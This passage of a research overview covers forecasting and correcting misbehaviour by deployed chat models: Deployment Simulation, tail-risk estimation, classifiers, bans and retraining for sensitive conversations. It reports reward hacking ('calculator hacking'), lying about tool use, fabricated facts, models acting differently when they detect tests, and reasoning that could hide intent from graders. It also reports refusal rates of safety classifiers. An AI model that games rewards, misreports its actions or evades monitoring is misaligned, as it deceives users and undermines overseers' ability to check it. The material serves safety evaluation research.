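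Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes a single run of the model. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled hundreds of answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key ingredient or step anywhere in the answer. In the most useful cases, no evaluation prompt worked more than half the time but some deployment prompt did. The forecast correctly predicted a success rate above half in 75% of these cases.

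The method also worked on prompts that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as instructions to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The team acknowledges that a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it would do with real tools.

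The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of their evaluation sets. Extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to a billion messages involves a factor of a million, at least a thousand times the largest ratio simulated. The small and large sets also came from the same prompt generator, whereas real users may send kinds of prompt that the developer's test lacks.

### When the line points too low

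*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) is mainly about the second of these problems. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists it under an earlier title, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. The paper splits the forecast's error into parts. One part is noise from fitting a line to a few scores, which usually makes the forecast too high and so errs on the safe side. Another arises if the true curve bends away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying part appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

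This happened with real prompts when Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and scored the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a narrow failure, and these models are small by current standards, but the result still weakens the case for relying on the 34% figure, which came from prompts that one model wrote from a template.

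A better forecasting method can't solve this if the ordinary prompts contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make the line fit. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "evaluation" set and a large "deployment" set, made the forecast, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error.

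One experiment used a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

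If a model's forecasts are too low, training can also make it more predictable by making it behave worse on the evaluation prompts. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by blocking training signals that would raise a prompt's risk. They also recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training, because a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer. So far they have trained only models with up to eight billion parameters.

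### Measuring one prompt properly

These forecasts can only be as accurate as the elicitation probabilities they use. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of fixed sentences, which misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. Sampling thousands of full answers to every prompt would solve this but take too much computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure the probability of any harmful answer with less computation.

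Testing only one answer per question can miss harmful replies that a model gives rarely. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with safety training, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when researchers took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful reply. With enough users, somebody will receive one of these rare replies, even though no single user is likely to ask the same question 10,000 times.

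Their method, importance sampling, starts by making an unsafe version of the model. The researchers shift its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, without retraining it. They sample answers from this version, in which harm is common, and give each harmful answer a weight equal to

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the real model would give a harmful answer. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. If 500 answers were sampled directly from the real model, there would be only a 5% chance that any of them was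 harmful.

These estimates took less computation, so the researchers could also test the effect of wording. They had another model rephrase each harmful question 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, rephrasing raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer that tested only the original wording would have thought the question safe. Estimates from 30% of the rephrased questions reliably forecast the worst cases in the other 70%.

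The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers of commercial chatbots don't. An AI judge decides which answers are harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimates. Angell and colleagues worked with harmful or leading questions and left ordinary user traffic to later research.

### Replaying past conversations

Ordinary traffic is the starting point of a method that OpenAI described in June 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives an overview, and the details are in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. (Marcus Williams also led the 2024 experiments in which chatbots learned to flatter simulated users.)

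Deployment Simulation takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. It cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message and has the model awaiting release write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. An AI grader then counts the known kinds, and the share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. If OpenAI releases the model, it can run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

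The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. OpenAI left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the results cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

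Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Models sometimes behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and conventional tests are easy to spot because they look like exam questions or request files with telltale names. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic.

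### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur, including hateful content, help with crime, encouragement of emotional dependence and lies about using tools. Across GPT-5.4 and earlier models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. OpenAI adds that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

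The table gives some of the results that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
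| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful, since it predicted the threefold rise almost exactly. But a developer that trusted the forecasts for emotional reliance and fabricated facts would have expected both problems to lessen, and both got worse.

Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They looked at cases where the rate of a fault had changed by at least half from one model to the next. Of the 13 cases that both methods covered, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the usual test in 7.

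The assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 was harder for Deployment Simulation to beat. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but was no better overall on the main statistical measure. Its advantage was clearer among behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, where it did better on eight and worse on three. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell in advance which behaviours will change that much. Before release, a forecast of a large change may be a real warning or an error in the simulation.

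The forecasts were also less strictly "pre-registered" than the word suggests. OpenAI filed one set before releasing GPT-5.4, then improved the simulation and filed a second set after the release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The published analysis uses the second set. With the first, the method's advantage over OpenAI's usual test was not statistically significant.

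### Calculator hacking

The best evidence that the method can find unknown faults involves the same behaviour as its worst forecast. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and regards it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT's traffic during the period.

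When Williams and colleagues later ran GPT-5.1 on conversations from before its release, the automated audit found calculator hacking. The earlier model had not behaved this way, but ordinary requests in those conversations led GPT-5.1 to do so. Someone writing test prompts by hand would have had to imagine this fault before testing for it.

This is one success, in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour, and the team calls it "limited positive evidence" of the audit's sensitivity. An audit of real conversations after the release of GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misbehaviour, so the team could not use that model to test again whether the method would have caught one.

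The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that calculator hacking would fall from 11 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, so any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. They found that the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

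They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users, which OpenAI has since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search gives different results a month later, and letting an unreleased model edit live files could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

For coding agents, OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools. In tests on its own employees' work, it gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A further model was then given a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources.

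### Computing power in place of test writers

Covering more situations with conventional tests means writing or collecting more prompts, whereas Deployment Simulation can replay more of the conversations that users have already had with the product. OpenAI concludes that the quality of this kind of risk assessment can "scale with compute, rather than the manual effort" of building more tests.

The details of the GPT-5.4 study show what this costs. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to catch a behaviour that occurred in at least one reply in 35,000. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average, which leaves little risk of fewer than ten. The number of conversations needed is therefore roughly

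n ≈ 20 / r

where r is the rate of the rarest behaviour the developer wants to catch. To find behaviours half as common, it has to replay twice as many conversations. A one-in-ten-million behaviour would take 200 million of them (an illustration using the same assumptions). The extra cost is all computing, but it rises quickly.

People still have to build the simulation, decide which behaviours count as faults, write instructions for the graders and check that the graders work. OpenAI describes the infrastructure as a one-time cost and reuses both the conversations and the graders for later models. It does not appear to have published how many staff hours the method saves.

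Deciding what to look for remains the most important of these jobs. None of the 20 behaviours is sycophancy, the fault in the GPT-4o update, although encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions are similar. Replaying a million conversations with the flattering model would have produced a lot of flattery, but a grader would have counted it only if someone had instructed it to. The open-ended audit might have caught it if the auditing model classified flattery as misbehaviour.

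Checking the graders matters because the same AI grader produces both the forecast and the figure that OpenAI later compares it with, so the study's main comparison can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both numbers are too low. OpenAI had validated its graders in earlier work, but a new product or a new kind of user can lead to answers that nobody has checked the graders on.

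Someone also has to check the analysis. After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. They corrected this error, which had made their method look better than it was, and another that had made OpenAI's usual test look worse.

### Trying it on public conversations

Outside auditors, who can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, can instead replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and users agreed to the publication of their anonymised chats. OpenAI had its newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with its own production data.

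Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but not useless. For the three models that Williams and colleagues compared, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. About 64% of the time, they could use WildChat to tell which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a separate analysis of five models and 19 behaviours, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of the forecasts based on WildChat conversations were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this imprecise cannot show whether a model stays within a strict limit, but they can separate common faults from rare ones. When given these old conversations, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often as in real use, even though most of the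 conversations were originally with models at least two years older.

WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours than for the others. Sheahan and Carroll associate these six with agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The six include lying about tools, claiming to have finished work and promising to continue in the background. The 37-fold figure is probably sensitive to a few very low counts, since in another part of the analysis the average error was only a factor of 3.6 across all eight misalignment behaviours, including the six agentic ones.

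Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the gap exists because WildChat contains few situations in which these faults can occur. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, which gives a model no long task that it could falsely claim to have finished. Newer public collections with tool use and longer conversations might narrow the gap, but somebody would have to persuade users to share their conversations.

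WildChat also lets researchers compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll sampled replies from 15 models made by four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Anthropic's Petri tool, the ranking based on these judgments was almost identical to Petri's.

That agreement is only partly reassuring, because Petri is meant to uncover serious failures such as deception and resistance to oversight, while many WildChat users were asking for routine help. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal something about a model's behaviour in more serious situations, or common faults, such as invented facts, may largely determine the Petri scores. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although replacing it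 with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking.

### What replaying old conversations can miss

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, a fault slightly rarer than that could occur almost 5,000 times daily. For rarer and more dangerous failures, the company still relies on people and software that try to provoke them.

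Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer could find rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong. The developer would then correct the estimate for this oversampling, much as Angell and colleagues correct for using an unsafe version of a model. This would help only with failures that some past conversation could trigger.

Past conversations can't cover tasks that arrive with a new product, such as OpenAI's dots agents. Attackers also change their prompts once they discover what works. Williams and colleagues found that changes in users' requests caused fairly small errors between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they caution against assuming the same after a big change in what a model can do. Even without such a change, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's use than between successive models. Updates to the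 standing instructions may explain part of that variation.

The simulation also covers only one reply. The earlier messages come from a user's conversation with the older model. If the new model would gradually draw that user into a delusion over 50 messages, the simulation might show only one slightly too agreeable answer. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though they give few details.

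Many of the misalignment forecasts depend on reading the model's reasoning, the notes it writes before its answer. For instance, OpenAI defines a fabricated fact as something the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. Without the notes, a grader can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning in the WildChat test, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could have been due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error increased most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. If future models write less readable notes or learn to disguise their intentions in them, graders could report falling rates of deception while the real rates rise.

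Nearly all the evidence for Deployment Simulation comes from OpenAI, which supplied the conversations, the models and the graders, and released only aggregate results. OpenAI also published unfavourable findings, including the method's failure to beat the previous model's rates overall, which makes the favourable ones easier to believe. But nobody outside the company can repeat the main study without its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll propose that AI companies test public collections of chats against their private data, so that outsiders know which faults a public collection can reveal and how large the errors are likely to be.

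## What does correction after release consist of?

When a fault reaches users, a developer can change the text the model reads, block some messages, restrict some accounts or replace the model. Rewriting the text takes hours, while training a better model takes weeks or months. Computers do most of the routine work, but people have to define the fault, settle disputed cases and check whether the correction worked.

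### New instructions, or a different model

The quickest correction is to rewrite the instructions that precede every conversation. OpenAI did this on a Sunday night to curb GPT-4o's flattery. Writing them takes the same effort for a thousand users as for a billion, and adds only a little text for the computers to process. But the model's weights don't change, so the old tendency may return in conversations where the user's messages influence the model more than the instructions do.

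Outsiders may never learn that a company has changed a released model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAI API twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. They point out that a company can quietly swap the model or edit its instructions, so an audit of a named model may soon be out of date.

A developer can also pass difficult messages to another model. OpenAI said on 2 September 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would start doing this for sensitive conversations within a month. By 28 September it was testing the system, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). When a conversation turns to an emotional topic, ChatGPT may switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering,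 or to a version of GPT-5 meant for such topics. Switching happens message by message and is temporary.

Sending sensitive messages to a reasoning model doesn't require anyone to retrain a model or read the conversation. The cost is mostly extra computing, since reasoning models use more of it per answer. Software has to identify which messages are sensitive, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### Why automatic flags create human work

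Classifiers, the next tool, filter messages and replies without changing the chatbot itself. They check the user's message, the reply or both, and can stop a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Training a classifier takes longer than editing an instruction, but once trained, it needs human help only when someone has to act on what it flags.

Suppose a classifier checks a billion messages, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. It detects 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If N is the number of messages, h the harm rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

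correct flags = N × h × d = 90,000

false alarms = N × (1 − h) × f ≈ 10 million

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, although the classifier is right about 99% of all messages. Harmless messages are so much more common that the small share flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones. At a service that receives a billion messages a day, spending a minute on every flag would take 168,000 hours a day, or 21,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

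A second, stricter classifier can check the flagged messages before any person sees them. The table shows what happens if this classifier keeps 90% of the correct flags and lets through either 1% or 10% of the false alarms. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What people receive | Correct flags | False alarms | Share correct | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the first stage flags | 90,000 | 10 million | 0.9% | 168,000 hours |
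| After a second stage that lets through 1% of false alarms | 81,000 | 100,000 | 45% | 3,000 hours |
| After a second stage that lets through 10% of false alarms | 81,000 | 1 million | 7.5% | 18,000 hours |

In the better case, 380 reviewers could do the work of 21,000. But the second stage also discards 9,000 correct flags, so the system misses 19,000 harmful messages instead of 10,000.

The last row may be more realistic. A harmless message that the first classifier wrongly flagged probably looks harmful in some way, for example because a novelist is writing about a murder, so the second classifier may flag it too. The second stage helps most when it uses information the first lacked, such as the rest of the conversation.

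The share of the remaining work that needs people depends on what the developer does with a flag. If a flag only blocks the answer, a false alarm annoys the user, who can rephrase the question. If a flag can lead to a lost account or a report to the police, a person should review it first.

### What the classifiers cost to run

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on classifiers of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People write a "constitution" of what is and isn't allowed, a model generates examples from it, and the classifiers learn from them. The human labour therefore goes mainly into writing the rules and testing the classifiers.

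According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers raised the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not a statistically significant increase.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic reduced the cost with a second stage. If screening a message costs c₁, the stricter check costs c₂, and a share p of messages goes on to the stricter check, the average cost per message is

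c₁ + p × c₂

In their first two-stage system, screening cost about a third as much as the stricter check, and about 10% of traffic went on to that check. If c₂ is 1, the total cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Screening accounts for 77% of that, so the first stage was the obvious place to save.

The team replaced the screening model with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes while it writes. On a comparable open model, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computing per word fragment than even a small separate classifier, so c₁ is close to zero. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stricter check, which brings the computing required down to about 0.055, an eighth of what it had been. The stricter check also uses the probe's score, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

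The new system adds about 1% in total to the computing for Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic, recording its decisions without enforcing them, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Out of a billion queries, the probe would send 55 million to the second stage, which would stop 500,000.

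Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as all refused queries, including any that should have been refused, so it is an upper limit on false refusals. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the previous generation of classifiers, which refused 0.073% of traffic, making the drop about a third. The reduction in computing is much better established than the reduction in refusals.

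Better screening didn't weaken protection, at least in Anthropic's tests. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the new system and found one serious weakness, a lower rate than for any earlier version.

These figures cover one narrow group of dangers. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for a different kind of harm, but each adds its own false alarms. For example, if 20 classifiers each wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of messages, users would get no answer to 1% of their messages. Faults such as flattery or coldness are also harder to define in a written rule than help with a nerve agent.

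Other developers use similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google system with two thresholds, where the share of cases falling between them determines how much extra computation is needed. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what a slower "Safety Reasoner" should assess, according to *Exstill* (2026), and sometimes runs the slower check in parallel so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, for signs of misalignment, which it says takes significant computing power. *Exstill* notes that the stronger classifier in a two-stage system receives only what the first one flags, so it can't correct the first one's misses.

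Filtering does not have to drive users away. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) assigned new users of the Chai app to different chatbots and counted how many came back after 30 days. One chatbot trained on users' own edits kept 27.6% more users than the baseline, and 34.5% more when a filter was added. All the researchers worked for Chai, and the chatbot was tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about a general assistant.

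### Accounts, appeals and reviewers

Account limits apply to people who keep causing trouble or who need more protection, whatever they send next. The mildest form changes what a user gets. OpenAI says in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it moves anyone it identifies as under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT. Software can make this change immediately, but an adult it mistakes for a child then has reason to dispute it.

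The harshest form of correction is a ban. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The table adds the counts for late 2024, which Anthropic (2025) published in February, and those for early 2025, which it published in August. The counts for late 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a developers' site that quotes a later edition. The last column is calculated.

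| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals upheld | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold in half a year, and successful appeals rose 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason. On its 2026 page, it counts violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. The August 2025 page didn't mention these, but Anthropic was already using the wider description for its late 2025 figures. More users, more fake accounts or more aggressive detection could each explain part of the rise.

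Automated bans created work for people. If each appeal took one person ten minutes, reviewing them would have occupied about eight people full time in late 2025 and about 64 in early 2026. The upheld appeals show that at least 42,000 of the bans were mistakes. The real number could be much higher, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, though those who did were probably more likely than the rest to have a good case.

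Some kinds of detection leave less for people to decide. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house in the same six months, and 84% of them came from comparing digital fingerprints of uploaded files with those of material someone had already identified. Another 2,018 reports began with a classifier that looks for material nobody has identified yet.

People do all the work of human review, correcting one case at a time. But reviewers can also improve the automatic tools, since every upheld appeal is an example of a mistake that a classifier could learn to avoid.

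### Going back and training again

If a new version of the model caused the fault, the developer can restore the old one. This took OpenAI about a day with GPT-4o and needed no new labels or training, but users lose any improvements in the new version. Restoring an old version doesn't help if every earlier version had the same fault, as with ChatGPT's answers to people who were losing touch with reality.

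Retraining changes the model's own tendencies, so it can help in conversations that no classifier flags. It is also the slowest tool and uses the most skilled labour. For its main correction of 2025, OpenAI compared a version of GPT-5 released on 15 August with one released on 3 October, seven weeks later. The company had started some of the work earlier, and its plan of 2 September ran for 120 days.

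### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

The October update addressed signs of psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI first wrote a detailed guide to each problem, which it calls a taxonomy, describing what such conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. It then built measurements, had outside experts review the definitions, retrained the model and measured again.

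More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors from OpenAI's network of clinicians wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's responses, gave general advice and rated answers for safety. For the final comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers to difficult prompts.

The table puts OpenAI's estimates of how common each problem is beside its three measures of improvement.

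| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in unwanted answers in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in unwanted answers compared with GPT-4o, graded by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Answers that met the guidelines in automated tests, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

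Some users show signs of more than one problem, so the percentages can't simply be added. At 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.07% is 840,000 people.

OpenAI's headline claim of a 65–80% reduction comes from its own measurements of real traffic. The clinicians found a smaller improvement of 39–52%, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o on prompts chosen to be difficult. Their disagreements with one another could also have hidden part of the improvement, since random grading errors make two models look more alike. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the reduction in real traffic to other new safeguards as well as the new model, so retraining alone may have achieved less than 65%.

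The automated tests show the largest gains. Failures fell by 89% for psychosis and mania (from 73% to 8%), 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. However, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models answered poorly. A test made of the old model's mistakes favours almost any new model, even one that makes just as many mistakes on other cases. AI models also graded the answers, using the same policies that OpenAI was training the new model to follow.

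The update had some small side effects. On a standard test of factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI gives no margins of error, but such changes are a reason to rerun all the old tests after retraining, even when the retraining was meant to fix a narrow fault. The company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, which should make the next release easier to check.

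A second round of corrections came in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT can read them in a later conversation. A question about medicine doses might seem routine alone, but not the day after a conversation about suicide. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Clinicians advised on when to create a note and how long it should stay relevant.

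In internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary user as a danger. OpenAI mentions no outside check of these results.

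### What independent tests found

The best-controlled early test took place just before the October update. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025, using 79 prompts containing psychotic symptoms and 79 similar prompts without them. Clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had written them. All three versions often answered the psychotic prompts badly. In the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher for psychotic prompts than for ordinary ones, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users’ psychotic ideations*. These results support OpenAI's view that it had a serious problem, but can't show whether the update solved it.

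Later reports were mixed. In December, eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025) reported on a Guardian investigation in which psychologists found that the free version of ChatGPT-5 still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the ChatGPT website as well as the programming interface that researchers normally use. Another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns, and research assistants graded each reply for unwanted behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much of this behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still showed a substantial amount and rarely contradicted the user. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface as on the website, so results from one may not apply to the other.

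*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. An AI judge checked each model's next replies. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, in 15.6% of the relevant replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. When it should have discouraged users from harming themselves or others, it did so 63% of the time, compared with 25% for the chatbots in the original conversations.

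Every model the researchers tested still showed some of the behaviours, and several of the behaviours got worse in long conversations. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers had chosen harmful conversations, so these rates don't measure how common the behaviours are in ordinary use. Their AI judge also agreed with human annotators on only 78% of messages, but that matters less for a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

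Other tests suggest that a newer model can be better in one respect and worse in another. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the score for detecting a crisis in mental health conversations rose from 8.03 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 8.95 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for safe advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. On questions about panic attacks, the safe advice score fell from 9.68 to 7.64.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) found harmful answers about self-harm and suicide in 12% of its tests of GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. If those figures are right, later releases undid part of the correction. But the study compared these models with Ash, a rival product that did far better, so its choice of prompts needs independent checking. 404 Media reported on a test of much longer conversations that placed GPT-5.2 among the safer models and GPT-4o among the riskiest.

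Most of this evidence suggests that ChatGPT handles delusions better than it did with GPT-4o. None of it confirms the figure of 65–80%, because outsiders can't measure answers in OpenAI's traffic. They also can't check the company's estimates of how many people are affected. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* claims that its estimate of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's, but it counted patients diagnosed with psychosis whose records described a chatbot making it worse. OpenAI counted users and messages with possible symptoms, whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse.

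### Duties that begin at 45 million users

The European Union could eventually give outsiders better access to this evidence. Under its Digital Services Act, a search engine or platform faces stricter duties once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 120.4 million users of ChatGPT's search feature. The European Commission then had to consider whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it should.

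The Commission agreed, and designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT is now one of 28 designated services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI doesn't have to comply with the stricter rules yet. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December, while Slaughter and May put it in January 2027.

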